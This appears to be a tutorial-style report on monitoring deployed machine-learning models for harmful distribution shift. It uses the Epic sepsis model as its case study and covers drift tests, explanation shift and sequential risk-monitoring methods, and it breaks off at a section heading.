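# Monitoring deployed AI systems for brittleness and designing interfaces for calibrated reliance

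## Brittle models and the path from monitoring to human decisions

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves while people use it. Developers test a machine learning model before release, and a good result shows that the model handles cases like those in the test data. In use, the cases may change, the new site may differ from the one that supplied the data, or the vendor may update the model. The software usually keeps returning answers in the same format and at the same speed, so a rise in wrong answers can be hard to see. Two groups need to notice it: operators, who are responsible for keeping the system working and see monitoring results across many cases, and users, who decide in each case whether to act on the model's output.

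### The Epic sepsis model

A well-documented field failure involved a model for predicting sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs stop working properly. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It computes a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared these scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). At a threshold score of 6, the model raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalised patients (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not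 received timely antibiotics, the group a warning could have helped most.

The study summarized the model's performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

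Part of that gap arises because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, a co-author, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong on its own terms. Epic responded in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher alert threshold would suit physicians and nurses. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but misses more cases, and because the AUC does not depend on the threshold, raising it would not change the figure of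 0.63.

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using a regression formula, and a hospital system can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the original at every site. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

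### Source, target and risk

The source is the data on which the developer validated the model, and the target is the data the model receives in use. For the first Epic model, the source was records from some 405,000 patient encounters, and one target was Michigan's hospitalisations. A label is the correct answer for a case, such as whether a patient had sepsis, and can be used to score the model's output. Labels often arrive late or not at all, and experts may disagree about what they should be, as the dispute over billing codes shows.

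A distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs and how often it has each label. A distribution shift is any difference between the source and target distributions. The difference can be in the inputs, in how common the condition is, or in how the inputs relate to the condition.

Risk is the model's expected loss on a distribution of cases. The loss is a penalty for each output, in the simplest version 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the risk is then just the error rate. In symbols, if f is the model, x an input, y its label and L the loss, the risk on a distribution P is

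R_P(f) = E_P[L(f(x), y)],

where E_P stands for the average over cases from P. A shift is harmful when it raises the risk by more than a tolerance ε that someone has fixed in advance: R_target(f) − R_source(f) > ε.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and tested on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 newer patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and wrongly flagged seven more people than its earlier performance implied, so its error rate rose by 8 percentage points. That shift is harmful if the tolerance is 5 points but not if it is 10. The choice of loss matters as much as the tolerance. If a hospital counts a missed case as ten times worse than a false alert, the same change adds 17 penalty units per 100 patients, compared with 8 when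 both errors count equally.

A monitor can raise false alarms or detect harmful shifts late. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when no harmful shift has occurred. Its detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between a harmful shift and the alarm. A more sensitive setting usually shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

### Brittleness and other kinds of failure

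Brittleness is a model's tendency to lose much of its accuracy when conditions differ modestly from those of its training or testing. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, illustrates it with a model that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. A hospital trains the model on negative images from one public collection and positive images from another. The collections differ in irrelevant ways, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, and the model relies on that difference. It performs very well on test images from the same two collections but worse on images from elsewhere. The example follows experiments by DeGrave and colleagues, who combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients and found that performance dropped.

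A model that does badly even on its own source data is inaccurate rather than brittle, and an ordinary test before release will expose it. The first Epic model was probably somewhat inaccurate and somewhat brittle. A comparison of nine networked hospitals, which Singh also co-authored, found that it did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across external validations. The model's coefficients were fixed, so the variation must come from the settings and from how each study defined and counted sepsis. It is hard to tell from the published figures how much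 each contributed.

Random error is the variation in how many errors an imperfect model makes when conditions haven't changed. A model with a true error rate of 10% will usually make between 4 and 16 errors in a batch of 100 cases. A single week with 14 errors per 100 cases is therefore weak evidence that the error rate has risen, but the same result week after week would be strong evidence. Much of the statistics of monitoring deals with telling these two situations apart quickly.

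In a deliberate attack, an adversary chooses an input to make the model give a wrong output, sometimes by changing a single pixel of an image. A model can be open to such attacks without being brittle in the sense used here, because ordinary changes of setting may never produce those inputs. Vandenburgh argues that the importance of attacks depends on how likely they are where the model is used. Common attacks amount to a distribution shift of their own, but if attacks are rare, a model that an expert could fool may still serve its users well.

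### How common decay is

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how models' accuracy changes over time without retraining. They tested four standard methods (ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network) on 32 datasets: weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from a later date. They divided the mean squared error on the later data by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means the error doubled. They kept only models that began with good accuracy and data without abrupt jumps. Of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, 91% showed degradation.

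That figure comes from four methods that all predict a number from tabular data, so it doesn't show how image or language models behave. Airports and stocks also make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and the paper doesn't say how large an increase had to be to count. The result supports the view that some decay is normal for frozen models of this kind, but it doesn't show how often the decay is harmful.

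The individual curves are perhaps more useful than the total. Some models lost accuracy gradually, while others held steady for a year and then failed abruptly. Two methods could behave quite differently on the same data, and some models stayed accurate through visible drift. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone cannot be the signal to retrain. If so, neither a model's age nor a change in its inputs can replace measuring its errors.

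### From log to decision

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 academic and industry publications and describes a basic architecture in which a monitor captures the model's inputs and predictions, computes metrics, looks for deviations and notifies engineers. There are numbers for each stage from the spring of 2020, because *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counts the original Epic model's alerts before and after the first Covid-19 cases. Here, an "alert" is the model's output about a patient, and an "alarm" is a monitor's message about the model.

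1. The system logs inputs and outputs, in this case the sepsis score of every patient.
2. The monitor computes a statistic from the log, such as the share of patients who trigger an alert on a given day.
3. It compares the statistic with a baseline. In the eight weeks before the first Covid-19 case, the share stayed at 9% or 10%.
4. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a limit. With a limit of 12%, say, the alarm would have come in the week that began 14 days after the first case, when the share reached 15%. One week later it was 21%.
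5. The alarm reaches an operator or a user, with enough context for that person to judge it.
6. That person acts: an operator may pause the model, retrain it or investigate further, and a user may check a patient more closely.

The University of Michigan's hospital learned of the problem from nurses, who reported too many alerts. It paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission. An automatic alarm might have come a week or two earlier, but that estimate relies on a 12% limit chosen with hindsight and on percentages pooled across all 24 hospitals.

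The distribution had plainly shifted, but such an alarm would also have left open whether the shift was harmful, meaning that it raised the model's risk. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so a larger share of them may really have needed attention. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure accuracy, so their data cannot settle the question. The alerts did place a burden on staff, as their daily number rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

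### Two audiences and two scales

Operators and users need different information because they make different decisions, though the same person sometimes does both jobs. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, points out that clinicians generally have to spot and report problems as users of AI, and may also govern its use as administrators. The same doctor may therefore have to decide whether to believe a particular alert about a patient and, as an administrator, whether the hospital should keep using the model.

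Reliance, the outcome that matters for the user, means acting on the model's output. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Reliance is appropriate when users follow correct outputs and overrule incorrect ones. Following an incorrect output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. Delivering a message does not ensure appropriate reliance. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026), a review of prediction models in clinical use, cites a deterioration warning at two hospitals that generated 175,357 alerts. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and the system had no measurable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care.

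The two questions also differ in scale. One concerns a change across many cases, which an operator can study with averages, while the other concerns doubt about a single case. To indicate doubt about a single case, a system may attach a confidence score to each output, a number meant to express how likely the output is to be correct. The score is calibrated if it matches observed frequency, so that outputs scored 80% are right 80% of the time. A system may also flag an out-of-distribution input, meaning a case unlike those in the source data.

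A model can perform well overall even when most of its individual alerts are wrong. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four systems in the 2026 validation, the new Epic model had an AUC of 0.92, which would have given an operator little cause for concern. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 20% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, because sepsis was rare. Among 10,000 encounters, about 180 involved sepsis, and the model caught about 108 of them. It also wrongly flagged about 4% of the other 9,820, or nearly 400. A nurse who treated each alert as a diagnosis would have been wrong about four times in five. As a prediction that sepsis would set in within the next four hours, a single score above the threshold was right 2% of the time.

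Reviewing individual cases can also miss a change in the overall pattern. However carefully a nurse examined a patient in April 2020, she could not have learned from a single alert that the alert rate had doubled. Averages, in turn, can hide growing uncertainty about individual cases. Vela and colleagues found models whose typical error stayed low as they aged, while the spread between their better and worse predictions widened.

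### Monitoring practice in 2026

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed current practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the work as NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026. They held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 experts from universities, companies and civil society, and one for 157 participants in a NIST consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring:

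- functionality, or whether the system continues to work as intended
- operations, or whether the infrastructure delivers consistent service
- human factors, or how people and the system interact, including the system's transparency and the quality of its outputs
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws, standards and other rules
- large-scale impacts, or whether the system promotes human flourishing

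Brittleness falls mainly under functionality, and reliance under human factors. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and security a smaller share. One participant wanted to track how well people and the system do together over time, or "joint human-AI performance". Rao and colleagues suggest that the imbalance, and the wide range of problems people raised about human factors, could mean that research has neglected the area.

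The evidence for that is suggestive at best. The workshop figures are shares of remarks and the literature figures are shares of papers with at least one relevant passage, so they are not strictly comparable. The reviewers found their papers through expert suggestions, searches and citation trails, and may have missed work on human factors in journals that do not describe it as AI monitoring. Participants also reported organisational gaps, such as uncertainty over who should monitor. Rao and colleagues judge that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still at an early stage. Hospitals have used prediction models for years, but Amusa and colleagues found that few published accounts of deployment there described any continuing monitoring.

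## Detecting that the data have changed

Operators can compare a model's recent inputs and outputs with earlier ones as soon as they are logged, but the labels needed to measure accuracy may take months to arrive. A bank, for example, has to wait to see whether borrowers default. Operators therefore commonly watch for changes in the data and treat them as a warning that accuracy may have fallen. This works only if the changes a test detects are also the ones that reduce accuracy.

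### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the label. P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y) how often each label occurs. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label for a given input, and P(X|Y) describes the inputs found among cases with a given label. The full distribution of cases factors in two ways,

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y),

and the usual names for distribution shifts depend on which factor changes:

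- In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a hospital starts to admit older patients, but a patient of a given age with given vital signs is as likely as before to have sepsis.
- In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Flu becomes more common in winter, but people with flu have the same symptoms as before.
- In concept shift, also known as concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. In a recession, loan applicants default more often than earlier applicants with the same income and debts.

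Definitions of concept shift vary. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also includes the arrival of a new class, as when a model trained only on dogs and cats receives a picture of a fox.

The categories overlap, because label shift can also change P(Y|X). Suppose that 90% of people with flu have a fever, as do 10% of people without flu. If the share of patients with flu rises from 5% to 20%, the chance that a feverish patient has flu rises from 32% to 69%.

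Real changes can also violate the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of an epidemic in which a disease becomes more common while mutations and partly effective vaccines alter its symptoms, so both P(Y) and P(X|Y) change.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. A music streaming service predicts which subscribers will leave, and people who listen less are more likely to do so. Then a step that joins two database tables fails, and the software records zero activity for some subscribers who are still listening. People with a recorded activity of zero are now less likely to leave than before, because many of them are active. This looks like concept shift in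 the recorded data, although the true relation between listening and leaving has not changed. The remedy is to repair the join, because retraining would only fit the model to the error.

### Tests on inputs and outputs

A two-sample test measures how much two sets of data differ and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A monitor might raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5%.

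The simplest approach tests each feature (input variable) separately. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

D = max over z of |F_source(z) − F_target(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of cases with a value of z or less. The population stability index (PSI), a common measure in credit scoring, sorts the values into bins and compares the share of source cases s_i in each bin with the share of target cases t_i:

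PSI = Σ (t_i − s_i) ln(t_i / s_i).

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates little change and a PSI above 0.25 indicates a large change. These thresholds are not derived from a false alarm rate.

As an example, suppose that a hospital's patients have become older:

| Age | Source | Target | Gap in cumulative share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 25% | 15% | 10 points | 0.051 |
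| 40–59 | 25% | 20% | 15 points | 0.011 |
| 60–79 | 25% | 30% | 10 points | 0.009 |
| 80 and over | 25% | 35% | 0 points | 0.034 |

The PSI is the sum of the last column, about 0.105, just above the limit for "little change". If the largest gap lies at age 60, D is 0.15. With n patients in each set, D is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds roughly 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.19 for 100 patients and 0.06 for 1,000. The same change in ages is therefore significant only in the larger sample.

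Testing many features produces false alarms. If a model has 50 independent features and the monitor tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.1% here. Repeating the tests every day creates the same problem, which sequential tests address.

Separate tests can also miss a change in how features go together. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead. It needs a similarity score k, which is close to 1 for nearly identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. If a and a′ are different source cases, and b and b′ are different target cases, then

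MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b).

When both sets come from the same distribution, cases are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. The software obtains a p-value by repeatedly shuffling the cases between the sets and counting how often the result is at least as large as the original.

Another method trains a classifier to tell old data from new. The classifier learns from half of the old cases and half of the new ones, and is tested on the rest. If the two sets are the same size and have the same distribution, it should be right about half the time. If it is right on 116 of 200 test cases, the data have probably changed, because guessing would do that well only about once in 70 attempts.

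All these methods work on a model's outputs as well as its inputs, but none can detect a change in P(Y|X) if P(X) stays the same. In that case, the distribution of a fixed model's outputs stays the same too. In the recession example, a bank whose applicants look the same on paper could not detect the rise in defaults this way, however much data it collected.

### The comparison in *Failing Loudly*

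An image consists of hundreds or thousands of pixel values, and tests that work well on a single number may work badly on so many. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an early comparison of methods for such data. They simulated ten shifts in two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). In some shifts, they added noise to the images or rotated, moved and enlarged them. In others, they removed images of one class or inserted images designed to fool the classifier. They also varied the share of altered images and the number of target images available to the test, from 10 to 10,000, and used a significance level of 5%.

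Most of the methods first compressed each image into a few numbers. One method did this with an untrained autoencoder, a neural network with random weights that reduces an image to 32 numbers. Another used the classifier that the monitor was meant to protect, and compared its probabilities for the ten classes. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that each of four methods detected.

| Method | 100 target images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
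|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD after an untrained autoencoder | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier telling old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the class probabilities did best overall, which is convenient because a deployed classifier usually produces those probabilities anyway. The size of the shift mattered even more than the method. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones, and even with 10,000 images it detected just over half of the small shifts.

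These were artificial changes to two standard image collections, so the ranking may not carry over to hospital records or text. Rabanser and colleagues wrote that best practice for high-dimensional data was still an open question, and Tamang and colleagues said the same seven years later.

Later work showed that tests on outputs can miss changes that cancel out. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that adds two features, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. If the features swap ranges, both inputs have changed completely, but the distribution of the sums stays the same. Detecting more shifts may also be the wrong goal. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful, much more than on whether it is a covariate or label shift.

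### Whether a detected change does harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas constructed a benign example of each of those two kinds of shift. In their covariate shift, the source cases are spread evenly over a square, and the target cases are concentrated towards one corner. The curved boundary between the two classes does not move, so a model that has learned it well still works. The model may make somewhat more mistakes, because the distributions they give imply that about 1.8 times as many target cases as source cases lie close to the boundary, where random noise decides the label. The shift is benign if the tolerance covers those extra errors.

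For label shift, they drew two classes from bell-shaped clouds of points whose centres are 4 standard deviations apart. The share of class 1 falls from 70% in the source to 30% in the target. The clouds hardly overlap, so the error rate of the best classifier for the source rises only from about 2% to 3%. In a variant where the shift can be harmful, the centres are 2 standard deviations apart and class 1 starts at 25%. If its share rises to 75%, the error rate doubles from 13% to 26%, but if its share falls to 10%, the error rate drops to 9%.

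The KS statistic doesn't reflect these differences. Along the line joining the centres, it is 0.38 for the benign shift and 0.34 for the harmful one, so an operator who ranked alarms by the size of the change would investigate the benign shift first. This happens because a change in class proportions is easier to see when the classes are well separated, and that separation also makes the classifier robust to the change.

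People can similarly misjudge how much an alteration to an image will harm a model's performance when they go by its appearance. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it digits that were blurred, displaced or crossed by a zigzag line. Displacement looks the least serious to a person, but it was the only alteration that consistently did substantial harm.

Large samples make the problem worse. With a million patients in each set, the threshold for the KS test is about 0.002, so a change of 0.2 percentage points in the share of patients under 60 could set off an alarm, though it would rarely affect a model's accuracy. A p-value measures the evidence that a change exists, and enough data can provide strong evidence of a trivial change.

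Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected a harmless shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be divided at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, with a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. They also divided photographs of rotating objects so that the source data showed one half of the rotation and the target data showed the other. The tests detected this more obvious shift too, and again accuracy did not suffer.

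### Evidence on drift and performance

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* says that, in practice, engineers rely on feature drift and data quality metrics "despite their weak correlation with actual performance loss". The paper cites two studies of practitioners' experiences for this.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers, reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Participants could easily detect shifts, but in five of the seven groups they struggled to tell technical failures from harmless changes. One participant said the metrics "naturally go up or down".

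*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 18 machine learning engineers. Several complained of alerts that arrived while the model was performing adequately. One engineer who worked on recommender systems estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could recall only one critical alert in years.

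Neither study measured a correlation between drift and accuracy. Engineers might see many pointless alerts because drift is only weakly correlated with accuracy, or because someone set the thresholds badly. People also tend to remember false alarms better than failures that triggered no alert. The interviews are therefore better evidence that false alarms are a heavy burden than that the correlation is weak.

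More direct evidence that drift is an unreliable sign of failure comes from Vela and colleagues, who tracked some models that stayed accurate through visible drift. The experiments on images support the same conclusion. Together, these results make a good case, but they don't show how unreliable a sign drift is in a typical deployment, which probably varies a great deal with the model and the data.

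### The case for checking inputs anyway

Many engineers keep checking inputs despite the false alarms because the checks need no labels and little computing power, and can run on each batch of data as it arrives. The checks are also well suited to detecting problems with data integrity, which were the dominant type of failure in six of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held.

Some of these faults are easy to recognise once someone looks. One team noticed that its model was processing fewer cases than usual and discovered that a feature was arriving empty. An engineer interviewed by Shankar and colleagues described data that should have covered 50 US states but contained only 40. Without a suitable check, such faults can last a long time. Another team took a few months to notice that a filter was discarding a quarter of its data.

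This defence is most convincing for simple rules about what the data must look like. A customer's age of 300 is wrong whatever the model's accuracy, and an operator can act on it without waiting for labels. A general test for change has no such standard of correctness, and can be set off as readily by a holiday as by a broken table. One of the teams in the focus groups got a clearer signal by acting only when several measurements changed together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of the predictions.

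Even a real fault isn't always urgent. Leest and colleagues point out that a failed join that empties a whole group of columns might have little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating another feature might do serious damage. The checks take little computation but can burden the people who handle the alerts. Shankar and colleagues found that engineers silenced alerts when too many were false, which could hide a real loss of performance.

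### Locating the change

Once a monitor detects a change, the operator needs to find out where it came from. Testing each feature separately shows which ones have changed. Dividing the data into subgroups, such as countries or types of customer, can narrow the search further. In one focus group, a practitioner described a shift in predictions that affected every subgroup, though in different ways. This suggested a fault inside the system, because an outside event would more likely have affected only some groups. The cause turned out to be an outage in a service that supplied the data.

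A classifier trained to tell old data from new can also rank individual cases by how confidently it assigns them to the new data. Rabanser and colleagues used this ranking to trace the change in MNIST to the sixes. They suggest having an expert label the top-ranked cases so that the operator can check the deployed model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, labeling one case in a hundred or a thousand gave a good indication of whether a shift was harmful. The method requires an expert who can label cases correctly and promptly.

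Some changes affect features that the model hardly uses. To filter these out, Mougan and colleagues look for explanation shift, a change in how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions. They measure each contribution with a Shapley value, which is the feature's share of the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction. For a linear model with independent features, the contribution of feature i is a_i(x_i − μ_i), where a_i is its coefficient, x_i its value and μ_i its mean, so a feature with a coefficient of zero contributes nothing, however far it drifts.

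Their detector works in three steps:

1. It computes the contributions for source cases that the model did not train on, and for the new cases.
2. It trains a second classifier to tell the two sets of contributions apart. An AUC close to 0.5 means that the model is using its features much as before.
3. If the AUC is clearly higher, the second classifier's coefficients show which features account for the difference.

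In one simulation with 50,000 cases, Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature that had no bearing on the label. A KS test on that feature detected the change, but tests on the contributions and the predictions did not. In another, they raised the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.2 without changing either feature's own distribution. KS tests on the two features did not detect this change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on their contributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The model depended on the product of the two features, so their correlation mattered.

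They also trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. In the 2018 data, the contributions had changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status was the main source of the difference.

Explanation shift shows that a model is behaving differently, which is closer to what an operator wants to know than a change in the inputs, but it doesn't measure accuracy. When the two features in the example swap ranges, their contributions change, but adding the features may still give the right answer. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't detect concept shift, because that requires labels.

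Knowing which features changed may not reveal the cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies that use information about the wider system to interpret a monitor's results. It describes an online shop where recorded page visits by younger users suddenly fall. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the operator can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, and the model may need retraining. Or a change in a database's format may have corrupted the records, which calls for a repair. The drop in visits looks the same in each case, so the operator needs other information to identify the cause, such as campaign dates, error logs and when each table was last updated.

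Much of this information exists, but someone often has to assemble it by hand. Only two of the seven focus groups had diagrams tracing how data flowed through their systems. A participant in another group recalled "a pretty busy two weeks" spent tracking a fault to a changed setting in the software that imported the data. The participant's team recorded each new version of its settings, but no one had linked those records to the alarms.

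A wrong diagnosis can itself cause a failure. In another account from that group, data from temporary events got into the training set. The retrained model adapted to a pattern that then disappeared, and its performance fell.

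## Testing whether errors have increased when some correct answers are known

Once some labels arrive, an operator can measure a model's errors directly instead of inferring them from changes in the data. As new labels come in, the operator has to keep deciding whether a higher error rate reflects a harmful shift or chance.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

An ordinary statistical test controls the false alarm rate only if the operator chooses the sample size in advance and runs the test once. Repeating it each day on new data raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many features does. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

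Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest day's, slows the growth in the chance of a false alarm, because successive tests share most of their data and so give similar results. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm still reaches about 19% after ten equally spaced looks and about 32% after fifty, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

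Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem on a simulated stream of zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6. They computed a standard lower confidence bound at 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. The bound should exceed the true mean at most 10% of the time. It met that limit at any single sample size, but the chance that it had exceeded the true mean at least once soon rose above 10%.

One remedy is a Bonferroni correction with unequal shares. If δ is the permitted overall false alarm rate, the i-th test can use a level of 6δ/(π²i²), because these levels add up to δ over an infinite number of tests. If δ is 5%, the first test has a level of 3% and the tenth a level of 0.03%. This controls false alarms, but later tests need very strong evidence to raise an alarm. The correction also ignores the overlap between tests on accumulating data, and Podkopaev and Ramdas obtained tighter bounds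 with methods designed for continuous use.

### A sequential test with a tolerance

Their own test looks only for harmful shifts, so it can ignore benign ones. With a tolerance of ε, the two hypotheses are

H₀: R_target(f) ≤ R_source(f) + ε
H₁: R_target(f) > R_source(f) + ε.

The loss has to lie within known limits, here 0 and 1. The operator can also test for a relative increase, such as a risk 20% above the source risk, or for a breach of a fixed limit, such as accuracy below 80%.

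Neither risk is known exactly, so the method puts a bound on each:

1. Before deployment, the operator computes an upper bound U on the source risk from n labelled validation cases. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for bounded quantities, U = observed risk + √(ln(1/δ_S) / (2n)). The true source risk exceeds U with probability at most δ_S.
2. After each new label or batch of labels, the monitor computes a lower bound L_t on the target risk from the t cases labelled so far. This bound has to hold at all times at once, so the probability that L_t ever exceeds the target risk is at most δ_T.
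3. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε.

The proof that false alarms stay below δ is short. Suppose that there is no harmful shift and that both bounds hold. Then, at every t,

L_t ≤ R_target(f) ≤ R_source(f) + ε ≤ U + ε,

and the monitor stays silent. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to fail, which has a probability of at most δ_S + δ_T. If the operator chooses these two values to add up to δ, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however often anyone checks.

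A series of bounds that holds at all times at once is a confidence sequence. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the error rate is higher than some value m. If Z_i is the loss on the i-th case, the wealth after t cases is

K_t(m) = [1 + λ_1(Z_1 − m)] × … × [1 + λ_t(Z_t − m)],

where the gambler chooses each stake λ_i from earlier cases only, and keeps it small enough that the wealth can't become negative. If the error rate really is m, each factor has an average of 1 and the game is fair. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, says that wealth in a fair game has a probability of at most δ_T of ever reaching 1/δ_T times its starting value. The monitor can therefore reject every m at which the gambler's wealth has reached 1/δ_T, and the smallest value that remains is L_t.

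### A worked example

Suppose a model made errors on 8% of 2,000 validation cases. The operator sets δ to 5%, splits it evenly between the two bounds, and tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points. Hoeffding's bound adds √(ln(40)/4,000), or 3.0 points, to the observed 8%. Adding the 5-point tolerance puts the alarm line at 16.0%.

If the error rate then jumps to 20%, starting with the first monitored case, the lower bound has to come within 4.0 points of the observed rate. Even the fixed-sample version of Hoeffding's bound, which allows only one look at the data, needs about 1,200 labelled cases to get that close. An always-valid version that Podkopaev and Ramdas describe needs about 3,000. At 50 labels a day, labelling takes 24 days for the fixed-sample version and 60 days for the always-valid one.

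Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it allows for the largest possible spread in the losses, which occurs at an error rate of 50%. Bounds that adapt to the observed spread can detect an increase much sooner. For example, suppose a gambler bets against m = 16% with a constant stake of 0.3. Each error multiplies the wealth by 1.252, and each correct output multiplies it by 0.952. At an error rate of 20%, the wealth typically grows by 0.56% per case and reaches 40 after about 660 cases. A real monitor would usually take longer, because that stake is close to ideal and the monitor has to estimate a good one from the data. In their simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that betting gave the most powerful tests.

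They also applied the method to an image classifier that outputs a set of possible labels, designed to contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest of three levels of simulated fog consistently set off the alarm.

### The running average

The example assumes that the error rate was 20% throughout the monitored period. If the rate changes during that period, the monitored quantity is the running risk, the average risk over all cases since monitoring began. The betting bound then no longer applies, and Podkopaev and Ramdas use another confidence sequence that allows the risk to vary.

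A long period of good performance then delays the alarm. After n cases at 8% and m more at 20%, the average exceeds 16% only if

(0.08n + 0.20m) / (n + m) > 0.16,

which means that m has to exceed 2n. A model that works well for 10,000 labelled cases and then deteriorates would need about 20,000 bad cases to move the average past the alarm line, and still more before the lower bound crossed it.

This slowness is sometimes useful, because a brief spike in errors won't set off an alarm. But it makes the method a poor choice for a model that has been running for years, unless the operator restarts the test.

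### Restarts, run length and detection delay

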